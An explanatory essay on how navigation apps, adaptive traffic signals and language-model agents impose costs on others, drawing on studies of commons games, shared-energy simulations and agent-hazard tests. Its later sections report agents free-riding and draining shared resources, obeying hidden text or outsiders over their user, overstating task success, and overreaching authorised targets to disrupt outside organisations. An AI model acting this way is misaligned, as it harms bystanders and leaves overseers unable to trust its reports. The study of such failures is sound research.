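Transport researchers call the loss from uncoordinated choices the *price of anarchy*. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes it as the difference between selfish routing and the best outcome for society. Mathematicians usually give it as a ratio. Here the ratio is 20,000/15,000, or 1.33, if only drivers are counted, and about 1.48 if residents are included.

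### Side streets or main roads

All the drivers in the example know the residential street. Before smartphones, most real drivers didn't know such shortcuts and stuck to freeways and main roads, according to Route Fifty. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) models the change by giving one class of drivers only limited knowledge of small roads. A similar model in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) starts with most traffic on the freeway. As more drivers use apps, the freeway may clear, but the traffic moves to streets with lights and stop signs, which handle it less efficiently.

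Alexandre Bayen, who worked on the 2016 model and then directed Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies, also presented a simulation of a freeway accident. When 20% of drivers used apps, queues formed at the off-ramps and slowed the freeway further, and the side streets also jammed. However, he told Route Fifty that nobody had yet worked out whether apps make traffic better or worse across a whole region.

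The computing part of that problem has since become easier. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a simulator that can run, in three minutes, a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area with rerouting for half of the drivers.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite shift in three Italian cities, with traffic moving from small roads to large ones. The researchers fed routes recommended by Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom into a traffic simulator. Highways and major arterials make up about 6% of these cities' road networks. Raising the share of drivers who follow an app from zero to 100% increased these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome.

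Much of the disagreement probably comes from the teams' different assumptions about drivers without apps. In the Berkeley models, these drivers know little about small roads, so an app mainly adds shortcuts to their choices. In the Italian simulations, they roughly know the whole network and take a route close to the fastest, with random errors. An app replaces their many slightly different routes with a few standard ones.

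The Italian team also requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and couldn't respond to accidents, which is when shortcuts look most attractive. Apps may therefore concentrate traffic on main roads on an ordinary morning and push it onto side streets when a main road jams. Each pattern harms different people. Complaints about shortcuts come from people on quiet streets, but in the Italian simulations, mostly people beside the busiest roads would breathe more exhaust.

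### Do apps relieve congestion?

Google has evidence that its app helps the people who use it. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and found that users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. Among users whose original route differed from the app's, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The averages for all users are about half as large, which suggests that the app changed the route for roughly half of them.

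The researchers worked for Google. Their headline figures cover the app's users, not the other people on the road, and come from the pandemic, when traffic was light. Arora and colleagues expected the emissions savings to grow as congestion returned. In the Italian simulations, whether savings grew with congestion depended on the city and on how many drivers used an app.

In light traffic, apps mostly reduced emissions, and the benefit grew with adoption. In heavy traffic, the results varied. Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions in Milan by 19–22% at full adoption, apparently because they moved cars to major roads that had room. In Rome, the apps sent drivers to major roads that were already busy. Emissions there fell at first as adoption grew, then rose above the level with no app, by 2.2% with Google Maps and 9.1% with Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues estimate that, for most services,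 the environmental benefits vanish at 60–80% adoption.

TomTom's eco-routing, which balances travel time and fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services. A route that would save fuel for one driver may not save any when thousands take it. Google estimates that 45 million people in Brazil took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025 and saved 2.1 million litres in total. That is about 47 millilitres each, so a small amount of extra congestion could cancel the saving.

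Apps may also make traffic less stable. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) show mathematically in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* that when most drivers use apps, congestion can swing back and forth between highways as drivers switch to the faster one. They propose limiting how quickly travellers react to congestion, which would work for the same reason as the random delays for heat pumps.

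Navigation apps can also be poor at detecting changed conditions, because they learn about roads from their own users. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, study routing that always sends each driver along the path that currently looks shortest. If the app assigns a high probability to a road being hazardous, it sends too few cars there to detect when the hazard has gone. Li and Duan prove that, in the worst case, the price of anarchy under this routing grows without limit as future travel matters more relative to today's. In their simulations, a mechanism that regulates drivers came close to the optimum on average.

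### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge to Manhattan. On 22 January 2018, the town barred non-residents from most of its roads during rush hours. The police chief said that navigation apps were steering thousands of cars a day into the town and that he had only 18 officers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018).

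Mayor Judah Zeigler said that traffic on one road rose from 4,000 vehicles a day to 12,000 when the bridge jammed. He said in The Press Group's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke* that closing 60 local roads was "never about reducing traffic" and that the aim was to move it to the main roads. This shift corresponds to the last row of the table in the worked example.

A representative from nearby Englewood said Leonia's road closures had a "major impact" on the residents of his ward (The Press Group's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*). Leonia had protected its own residents from one harm by creating another for people who had no vote there. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* quotes an article by the transport researcher Jane Macfarlane, who reports that towns with such closures also found that local businesses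 suffered. Before that, she writes, residents elsewhere had tried logging fake accidents in the apps, and some towns had installed speed bumps to make the shortcuts slower.

*Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (Bariso, 2018) voided Leonia's first street-closure ordinances because they affected a state road and the state's transportation department hadn't approved them. The ordinances carried a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail. Leonia then passed new ones that would have restricted about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The state rejected those without examining the town's evidence, and *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2020) ordered a proper review.

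After that review, the state rejected the ordinances again. Its traffic counts indicated that drivers leaving the highways to cut through Leonia were not the cause of the town's traffic patterns, and it expected the closures to create more problems and hazards. The town was still relying on a 1998 report, which long predated phone navigation apps. The Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

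The judges considered only whether the state's decision was reasonable, so their ruling doesn't settle how much traffic the apps had sent. It does weaken the usual account that apps overran a quiet town. WNYC notes that drivers had used Leonia as a detour for decades, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the traffic the apps added from the earlier detour traffic.

Evidence from other streets has the same gap. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles blame apps for a series of crashes. They may be right, but a reliable estimate of the apps' effect would need crash and traffic counts from before the apps were in use and from similar streets.

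Communications of the ACM reports that Mitch Bolinsky, a Connecticut legislator, proposed a more targeted approach, which would require developers to remove small local roads from their algorithms. This resembles Leonia's closures without the fines, since drivers who already know the roads could still use them. But apps couldn't send drivers down these roads when a crash had blocked every alternative and the extra capacity was most useful. In the same article, Macfarlane said she knew of no changes the companies had made to their routing software to address the problem.

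### Empty roads in a wildfire

In December 2017, the Skirball Fire closed the 405 freeway in Los Angeles. Officials said navigation apps had directed some drivers avoiding the closure into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Police asked drivers not to use the apps near the fires.

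An app measures how fast traffic is moving and treats an empty road as a fast one. This rule almost always works, but during an evacuation a road may be empty because everyone has fled. LAist found that nobody had sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone, which is a failure at the first step of the four-step test. The city did share road closures with Waze, but each report from officers on the ground went through several checks, which prevent false closures but also delay reports of real ones in a fast-moving fire.

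The police warning may have been mostly precautionary. A police spokesperson told Jalopnik that the department wasn't aware of specific incidents (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*). According to a motion quoted by Orange County Coast, however, apps were directing drivers into the evacuated areas because the data showed no traffic there.

By the morning of 7 December, Waze said it had worked with the city to close about 110 dangerous road segments in the app and was showing evacuation routes, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The routing software could use the closures without new training once someone entered them. Officers stood at key junctions to stop drivers whose apps had not yet updated (CBS News, 2017).

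### A charge inside the routing software

Routing software can apply a corrective charge without collecting money. If it adds 10 minutes to its estimate for the residential street, it will recommend the street only when taking it actually saves more than 10 minutes.

The adjustment doesn't have to be exact. If the software in the worked example counts only half of the delay each car causes to others, 667 cars use the street and total travel time is about 15,560 minutes, which achieves 89% of the possible saving. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, by Çolak, Lima and González, modelled centrally planned routes in real cities and also found that a moderate weight on the social good was enough to save substantial travel time.

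Google has tried this on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in 10 large US cities. The team chose roughly 100 congested road segments in each city and changed Google Maps to penalize routes that used them. The app then preferred alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips.

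The team switched the whole city between the modified and normal routing on alternate days. Comparing drivers who got different advice on the same day would have understated the benefit, because cars that leave a congested road also speed up the cars that stay. Cornacchia and colleagues note the same difficulty in their simulations.

On modified days, speeds on the targeted segments were about 2% higher and fuel consumption was 0.5–1.0% lower. Across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% in the busiest hours. A 0.35% gain saves only about four seconds on a 20-minute drive, but the intervention was small, and Google estimates that it could cut emissions by thousands of tonnes per city each year.

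This experiment is the best evidence so far that an app can reduce the delay its users cause other drivers. Google was testing its own product, but it published the results in *Nature Cities*, and Bayen was a collaborator. The experiment spread drivers across routes, much as he had proposed in 2018. He also wanted rival apps to coordinate, but this experiment involved only one app.

Arora and Kreidieh say that all road users benefit. Their results cover speed, fuel and emissions, which support that claim for the average driver but don't show that people who live beside the roads benefit. In Atlanta, the software moved traffic from a central highway to a larger number of segments, mostly around the edge of the region, and traffic on each increased slightly. Limiting the alternatives to similar types of road should have kept most highway traffic off residential streets, protecting residents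 even though the software assigns no value to their peace and quiet.

A larger intervention would be harder because apps can only advise drivers. To get from 20,000 minutes to 15,000 in the worked example, an app would have to persuade 500 drivers to spend 20 minutes on the highway while the others take 10 on the street. Some would ignore the advice or switch to a rival app. If the drivers took turns, each would average 15 minutes, but they would have to trust the app on days when it sent them the slow way. Google avoided this problem by choosing alternatives that took about as long, which also limited how much congestion it could remove.

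The constraint weakens when software drives the car. Thai and colleagues note that their model applies equally to driverless vehicles that follow the shortest path. A company that owns a fleet could spread its cars across different routes without persuading anybody. It could also send them all down the same residential street, and passengers probably wouldn't object.

### Signals that set their own timing

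Drivers have to obey traffic signals, so they don't need to be persuaded. Most signals either repeat a fixed plan for the time of day or extend a green light when a sensor in the road detects a car. Adaptive signals recalculate their timing from current traffic.

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a well-known American adaptive signal system. The computer at each junction predicts when groups of vehicles will arrive and calculates the order of green lights that would minimize their total delay. It then sends the next junctions a forecast of the vehicles heading their way, and can repeat the calculation every second. Surtrac is a planning program, not a trained neural network, and it adjusts the signals without an engineer approving each change.

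City Brain, which Alibaba built with the city of Hangzhou, combines camera footage with other data from across the city. It detects incidents, adjusts traffic signals and can clear a path for ambulances. Cugurullo treats "city brains" as a category of urban AI, alongside driverless cars and robots.

Google's Green Light has a degree of control closer to that of a navigation app than that of an adaptive signal. It uses Google Maps data to infer how traffic moves through a junction and recommends changes to the signal's timing, which a city engineer can accept or reject. The signal may stay on a conventional fixed plan.

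| | Who decides | What it tries to reduce | Best-known claim | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surtrac | Software at each junction | Vehicles' total delay | Travel time down by about 25% at nine junctions | Its developers |
| City Brain | City platform, with police and officials | Congestion and emergency response times | Traffic about 15% faster in a trial area | Alibaba and the city |
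| Green Light | City engineers | Stops and emissions | Up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions | Google |

None of these figures comes from an independent evaluation. Surtrac's has the clearest method, since its developers timed drives through Pittsburgh's East Liberty district with the old signal plans and then with Surtrac. The drives show how travel changed for cars on those routes, but a 25% gain over one district's old timing plans may not carry over to a city that keeps its plans up to date.

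Green Light's figures are early estimates of what is possible, as "up to" indicates, and are weak evidence about a typical junction. Arora and Kreidieh write that the project has "already demonstrated the power" of this kind of intervention, but give no results for it. A version of their alternating-day experiment would suit signals well, because engineers could switch between two timing plans as Google switched between two kinds of routing.

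City Brain's supporters also cite Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities. The ranking used data from Amap, Alibaba's mapping company. Even with perfect data, it would be weak evidence about City Brain, because Hangzhou was also opening metro lines and limiting car registrations in those years, and a city can move down the list when traffic gets worse elsewhere.

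### Whose waiting time counts

*The governance of artificial intelligence in the "autonomous city"* warns that AI's decisions are not guaranteed to match human values. At a traffic signal, whether they do depends largely on whose waiting time the software counts.

Suppose a traffic signal can hold the green on a main road for another 20 seconds. This would save 12 approaching cars 15 seconds each, or 180 seconds in total, and delay three cars on the side street by 20 seconds each, or 60 seconds in total. Software that minimises vehicle delay will hold the green. But if 10 people are also waiting to cross the main road, they lose another 200 seconds between them. If each car carries one person, holding the green adds 260 seconds of delay to save 180, so the signal should change.

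The software can't make that calculation if its sensors detect only vehicles. A push button signals that somebody wants to cross, but not how many people are waiting. Engineers protect pedestrians with constraints, such as a minimum crossing time and a maximum wait. Like the fixed cap on the office tower's water use, these limits prevent the worst outcomes, but the software can still keep ten people waiting until the limit every time.

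Side streets do better with a program such as Surtrac, because it counts every vehicle it detects, whichever road it is on. Minimising total delay can still be unfair to the people who live on those streets. If the main road is always busier, the side street always waits, and the same few households lose time every morning even though the average delay falls.

The headline figures don't include pedestrians' waiting time and can't show much about *induced traffic*, the extra trips people make because driving has become easier. If better timing cuts each car's emissions by 10% and the faster road attracts 10% more cars, total emissions fall by only $1 - 0.9 \times 1.1 = 1\%$. People may take months or years to change where and when they drive, so timed runs soon after an installation would miss most of the induced traffic. Hangzhou's congestion ranking would reflect some of it, but mixed with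 the effects of everything else that changed in the city.

Navigation apps could speed up the process. If new signal timing saves a minute on a corridor, an app will detect the saving and may send more drivers there within days. Techdirt warns that engineers who base traffic control on wrong assumptions can make the problems worse.

### Learned signals in unfamiliar traffic

Researchers have also trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning, usually in simulators. The reward might be the negative of the total queue length, so the controller learns which green lights shorten queues. But a concert, a crash or a new routing algorithm can produce traffic that its training didn't include.

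In 2019, Filipe Rodrigues and Carlos Azevedo used simulations to test learned signal controllers under surges in demand from special events, roads partly blocked by incidents, and broken sensors. They treated each as a separate threat and proposed design changes to limit the damage. In 2021, James Ault and Guni Sharon compared several leading learned controllers in simulations based on real cities. They found that earlier methods were not robust when junctions had more realistic layouts or sensors worked differently. A simpler approach, in which each junction's controller learned independently, often did better.

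Both results come from simulators, so they show that learned controllers can be fragile but not how often they would fail on real streets. They suggest that a city should ask a supplier how its controller performs when a sensor is missing or a lane is closed, not only on an average weekday.

Some failures come from limited sensors and can happen with ordinary software. A sensor that covers the last 50 metres before a junction can detect a queue of about eight cars at most. The controller gets the same reading from a queue of 40 after a football match, so it gives the side street only enough green time for eight. More training wouldn't help, because the sensor data is the same in both cases, but data from phones in the waiting cars could show how long the queue really is. A stalled robotaxi causes the opposite error, because the sensor registers a car that needs a green light when the car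 isn't going to move.

Signals have good protection against the most dangerous errors. A separate monitor in the roadside cabinet checks for conflicting green lights and switches the junction to flashing signals if it finds any, whatever software set the timing. Adaptive signals can also return to a fixed plan. The fixed plan won't clear a queue of 40 cars quickly either, but an engineer who knows about the football match can prepare a special plan for that evening, as cities did long before they had adaptive signals.

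## General-purpose AI agents and shared resources

An engineer who has read about a football match can prepare a special signal plan for it. A signal controller has no input for a fixture list, but large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can take in fixture lists, evacuation orders and notices from the water company without anyone building a separate data feed for each. A language model with tools for issuing commands and checking the results becomes an *agent*, which works through a task in many steps.

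A language model that can read news and public announcements could help with some of the earlier failures. It could gather overnight the school-closure announcements that PJM had no feed for. In the office tower, it might find a local news report of the burst main and explain why the neighbours' taps were dry.

Such an agent must be able to explain an external cost, give the neighbours' loss enough weight to change the cooling, and carry out that decision over dozens of steps while equipment fails and people send it messages. Each ability needs separate evidence, because a model that can explain water shortages well may still choose the wet towers.

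### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of how well general models handle new situations, using short computer games invented for the purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and the foundation keeps most of the games secret so that developers can't train on them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation used only those games that at least two of them solved completely on their first encounter.

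The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Because the formula punishes inefficiency so heavily, that doesn't mean it solved one game in 200.

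By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, and condenses long histories so that they still fit.

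Much of the gap between the two scores seems to come from memory. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

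The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other companies' models, because the standard harness gives them all the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model. But a grid company that bought Astra would presumably use the best harness available, so its results may be closer to the higher figure.

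With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate trial that let it run code in a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote programs to model the patrols and compare its predictions with what it then observed. A plant controller that did this could detect when its model of the plant was no longer accurate.

### From a game to a power grid

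Astra's result weakens the claim that AI can cope only with situations that closely resemble its training data. Some doubt remains, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the secret ones. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. It designed the third version's secret games to be very different from the public ones so that such training would help less.

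The games are also easier than running a power grid because nothing changes until the player acts. A general model that needs several seconds to respond could advise on the next day's schedule, but would be too slow to decide whether a data centre should stay connected through a voltage dip.

In a game, it is also harmless to press a key just to find out what it does. Suppose an agent needs 30 exploratory actions to understand an unfamiliar fault on a grid, and each has a 1% chance of cutting off customers. The chance that at least one does so is

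$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

The agent could experiment in a simulator first, but the simulator would have to be accurate for a fault that its builders hadn't anticipated.

ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its harness also supplies all the information needed to solve each game, so the test doesn't cover situations where the important fact is missing, as it was at each of the Virginia data centres that disconnected in 2024.

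Winning a game also doesn't harm anyone else, so even a perfect score provides no evidence about how much weight a model gives to harm it causes others.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 months.

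If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so fishing can continue indefinitely. If each tries to catch 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents empty it. Each has then caught 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at the lower rate. Even a selfish agent therefore catches more over the year by limiting its monthly catch, provided that the others do the same.

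Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery and two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, five times each. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

The models seem to have had trouble working out the consequences of their catches. Those that were better at calculating the sustainable limit survived longer. The researchers then used a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" to tell the agents that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months.

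That is a large improvement, but the prompt also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them couldn't calculate. The limit may have helped more than the moral reasoning. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the limit and others only the question. The distinction matters for infrastructure because a conventional controller can also stay within a limit that somebody else has calculated.

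### Free riders and kings

These GovSim results are dated because the models are several generations old. Better reasoning should help with the arithmetic, but it may also help an agent see how to profit at the others' expense. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a public-goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to the giver and 1.37 to the other six combined. Each agent therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

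The researchers counted an agent as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer. The free-rider share was 69% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview, but zero for all four models without special training in reasoning. The prompts didn't give the agents a goal. In the runs that failed, the agents' explanations tended towards self-interested calculation, so they seem to have understood the benefit to others but given it little weight. More reasoning didn't always increase free riding. Another model, o3-mini, had a free-rider share of 7% at low reasoning effort, zero at medium and 30% at high.

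*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested newer models on a game similar to GovSim. Four agents draw on a pool that doubles each round, up to a limit. When the agents were equals, GPT-5 and o3 sustained the pool in every run. GPT-4o did too, despite succeeding in only 53.3% of its GovSim runs, so Borah's game is probably easier.

One reason may be its small incentive to overuse the pool in any one round. Money left in the pool also scores points, which the four agents split equally. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point but loses 0.75 points from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 0.25 points. The other three agents lose 2.25 points between them.

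Borah then made one agent a "king", who chooses last and may take everything that remains.

| Model | Four equals | One king |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% |

The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each setting had only five runs, so o3's 40% is two runs. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share. A selfish planner would do the same, because preserving the pool benefits it only while more rounds remain. The pool's survival therefore doesn't prove that the king gave any weight to the others.

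This matters because people who bear an external cost often have no power over whoever imposes it. The office tower's neighbours couldn't reduce its water supply in return.

### A shared battery in a shortage

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a setting closer to a power grid. In its simulation, four agents each run a household that generates electricity by day and needs more at night than it generated. They can draw the shortfall, 11 kWh a night in total, from a shared reserve. The reserve refills fastest when half full and hardly at all when nearly empty.

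The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity supply going. In the prompt, they told the agents that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but they didn't ask them to cooperate or give them a way to communicate. They ran the simulation with four refill rates. The table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it refills fastest, averaged over 24 rounds.

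| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as it could meet their needs, but drained it in a shortage. At the lowest refill rate, the reserve ran practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The households could have prevented this by each giving up about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of their demand, if we ignore losses and battery wear.

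The same four households later ran short, so the agents weren't simply putting themselves before the others. The researchers calculated what selfish users would do if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. Supply ten rounds ahead then counts about 60% as much as supply now, and such users preserve the reserve. At 90%, it counts only 35% as much, and they drain the reserve about as far as the language models did. The agents may have been this short-sighted, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

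At the lowest refill rate, high reasoning effort reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

By contrast, the researchers calculated that a simple rule would preserve the reserve. Every household would contribute, save and request fixed fractions of its energy, chosen to benefit the group. Conventional automation could follow that rule once somebody had worked out the fractions, but it would need new fractions if the refill rate changed.

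The study used small, cheap models and, like the other commons experiments here, no real equipment. Real batteries also don't refill themselves as a fish stock does. The study was inspired by a proposal for language-model assistants in grid control rooms, where people supervise them and a simulator checks their commands. Such checks should catch a command that would immediately overload a line, but they would catch the slow draining of a reserve only if the simulator ran many rounds ahead.

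An agent can also take too little from a shared resource. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) analyses an experiment in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude read a description of a shared resource at risk. They took very little from it and went bankrupt, although the simulation contained no such risk. The paper suggests that they followed the story in their instructions and ignored the actual payoffs, but acknowledges that it did not properly test this. If that explanation is right, an agent whose instructions describe a drought might keep rationing water after the reservoir has refilled.

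### When every agent is a copy

Putting a general-purpose model in every thermostat wouldn't by itself stop them from all starting at 6 AM. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model eight balls to collect without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With randomness turned off, both copies chose the same ball, failed, revised their choices in the same way and failed again. Naming one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because neither label indicates which ball to take.

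Randomness helps, as it did with the heat pumps, but only up to a point. If $N$ identical agents choose independently among $K$ targets, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right).$$

If agents independently pick from eight targets at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is 87.5% with two agents but about 41% with four. Asking each agent to predict what the others will do is also unreliable, because identical agents tend to make the same prediction and react to it in the same way.

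Yuan and colleagues instead prompt each agent to decide how the group should divide the task, based on the situation all the agents can see, and then to take the part that matches its own role. Because the agents reason alike, they usually arrive at the same division. In GovSim, agents prompted this way achieved a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

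Numbered thermostats could use the same method to compute a common timetable and each take its own slot. But every thermostat would need data on how many others there were and when the grid was under strain.

### Many steps and other people's messages

An agent that has made a good decision still has to carry it out. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks in apps, such as changing a password, and then added four hazards to the same tasks:

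- Somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- Text hidden in a record tells the agent to do something else.
- A message invites the agent to make changes in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- A command returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it took effect.

With all four hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The share of runs in which agents overstated their success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%.

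These were app tasks, so the percentages don't transfer to a pumping station, but some of the hazards do. An agent might order a sluice gate to open another 10 centimetres and get an error message even though the gate has moved. If the agent repeats the order without checking, the gate opens 20 centimetres instead of 10 and may flood someone downstream. Engineers can prevent this mistake by making the gate's controller accept only commands that name a final position, such as "open to 10 centimetres", because these are safe to repeat.

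Requests from people other than the user are harder to handle. They were the most damaging hazard for the stronger models, which often obeyed them over the user's instructions. In this test, the agent should refuse such requests. But people who bear an external cost are never the agent's user, and a message from them may be the only evidence of the cost. The office tower's agent would need to treat a notice from the water company as information about the shortage, without letting strangers turn off the cooling by email.

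In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories also caused problems for outside organisations, including the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, while pursuing a task. OpenAI then built a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did.

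This result comes from the developer itself and covers one kind of overreach. Staying within an authorised target is a constraint, like the cap on the office tower's water use. It protects outsiders whose systems the agent would otherwise break into, but an agent can obey it and still drain a reserve that it has permission to use.

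## Methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions and counting costs to others

A rule against going beyond an authorised target protects outsiders from one kind of harm that someone anticipated. Researchers have looked for more general methods that would flag any unfamiliar input and discourage any damage to outsiders, without needing a list of either. Some work well under the right conditions, but all depend on information that the training data can't supply.

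### Scores and thresholds

Most novelty detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score is too low. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, wrote this rule as

$$x \text{ is familiar if } E(f(x)) \ge \lambda,$$

where $f(x)$ is a neural network's raw output for the input $x$, $E$ turns that output into a single number, and $\lambda$ is the threshold.

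A common score is the network's confidence in its first choice. Take a network that sorts the vibrations of a water pump into normal running, a worn bearing and a blocked inlet. If its raw outputs for these are 4, 1 and 0, its confidence in "normal" is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^0} \approx 94\%.$$

Outputs of 1, −2 and −3 give the same 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the outputs. But the lower outputs may be a sign that the vibration doesn't resemble anything in the records. Another score, called energy, is the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator. It falls from about 4.1 to 1.1, so it could detect the drop in outputs.

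To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that this figure doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. That makes it convenient for benchmarks, but it doesn't show what share of alarms will be false, which matters most to the people who answer them.

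### When 99 alarms in 100 are false

Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar case, and a detector catches 99% of these but raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar cases. Over a million decisions, it would produce the following results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Familiar | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. If a fleet makes a million such decisions a day and a person spends one minute on each alarm, reviewing them takes 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Less than two of those hours go to real cases. Staff who see about 100 false alarms for every real one may start to approve everything, including the real cases.

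A single cooling plant that makes a decision every five minutes would have about three false alarms a day and one real case every five weeks. If each alarm returns the plant to its conventional rules for a while, the false ones waste a little electricity. But when a false alarm stops a car in a traffic lane, other people bear the consequences, so the same error rates can be acceptable for a cooling plant and unacceptable for a car.

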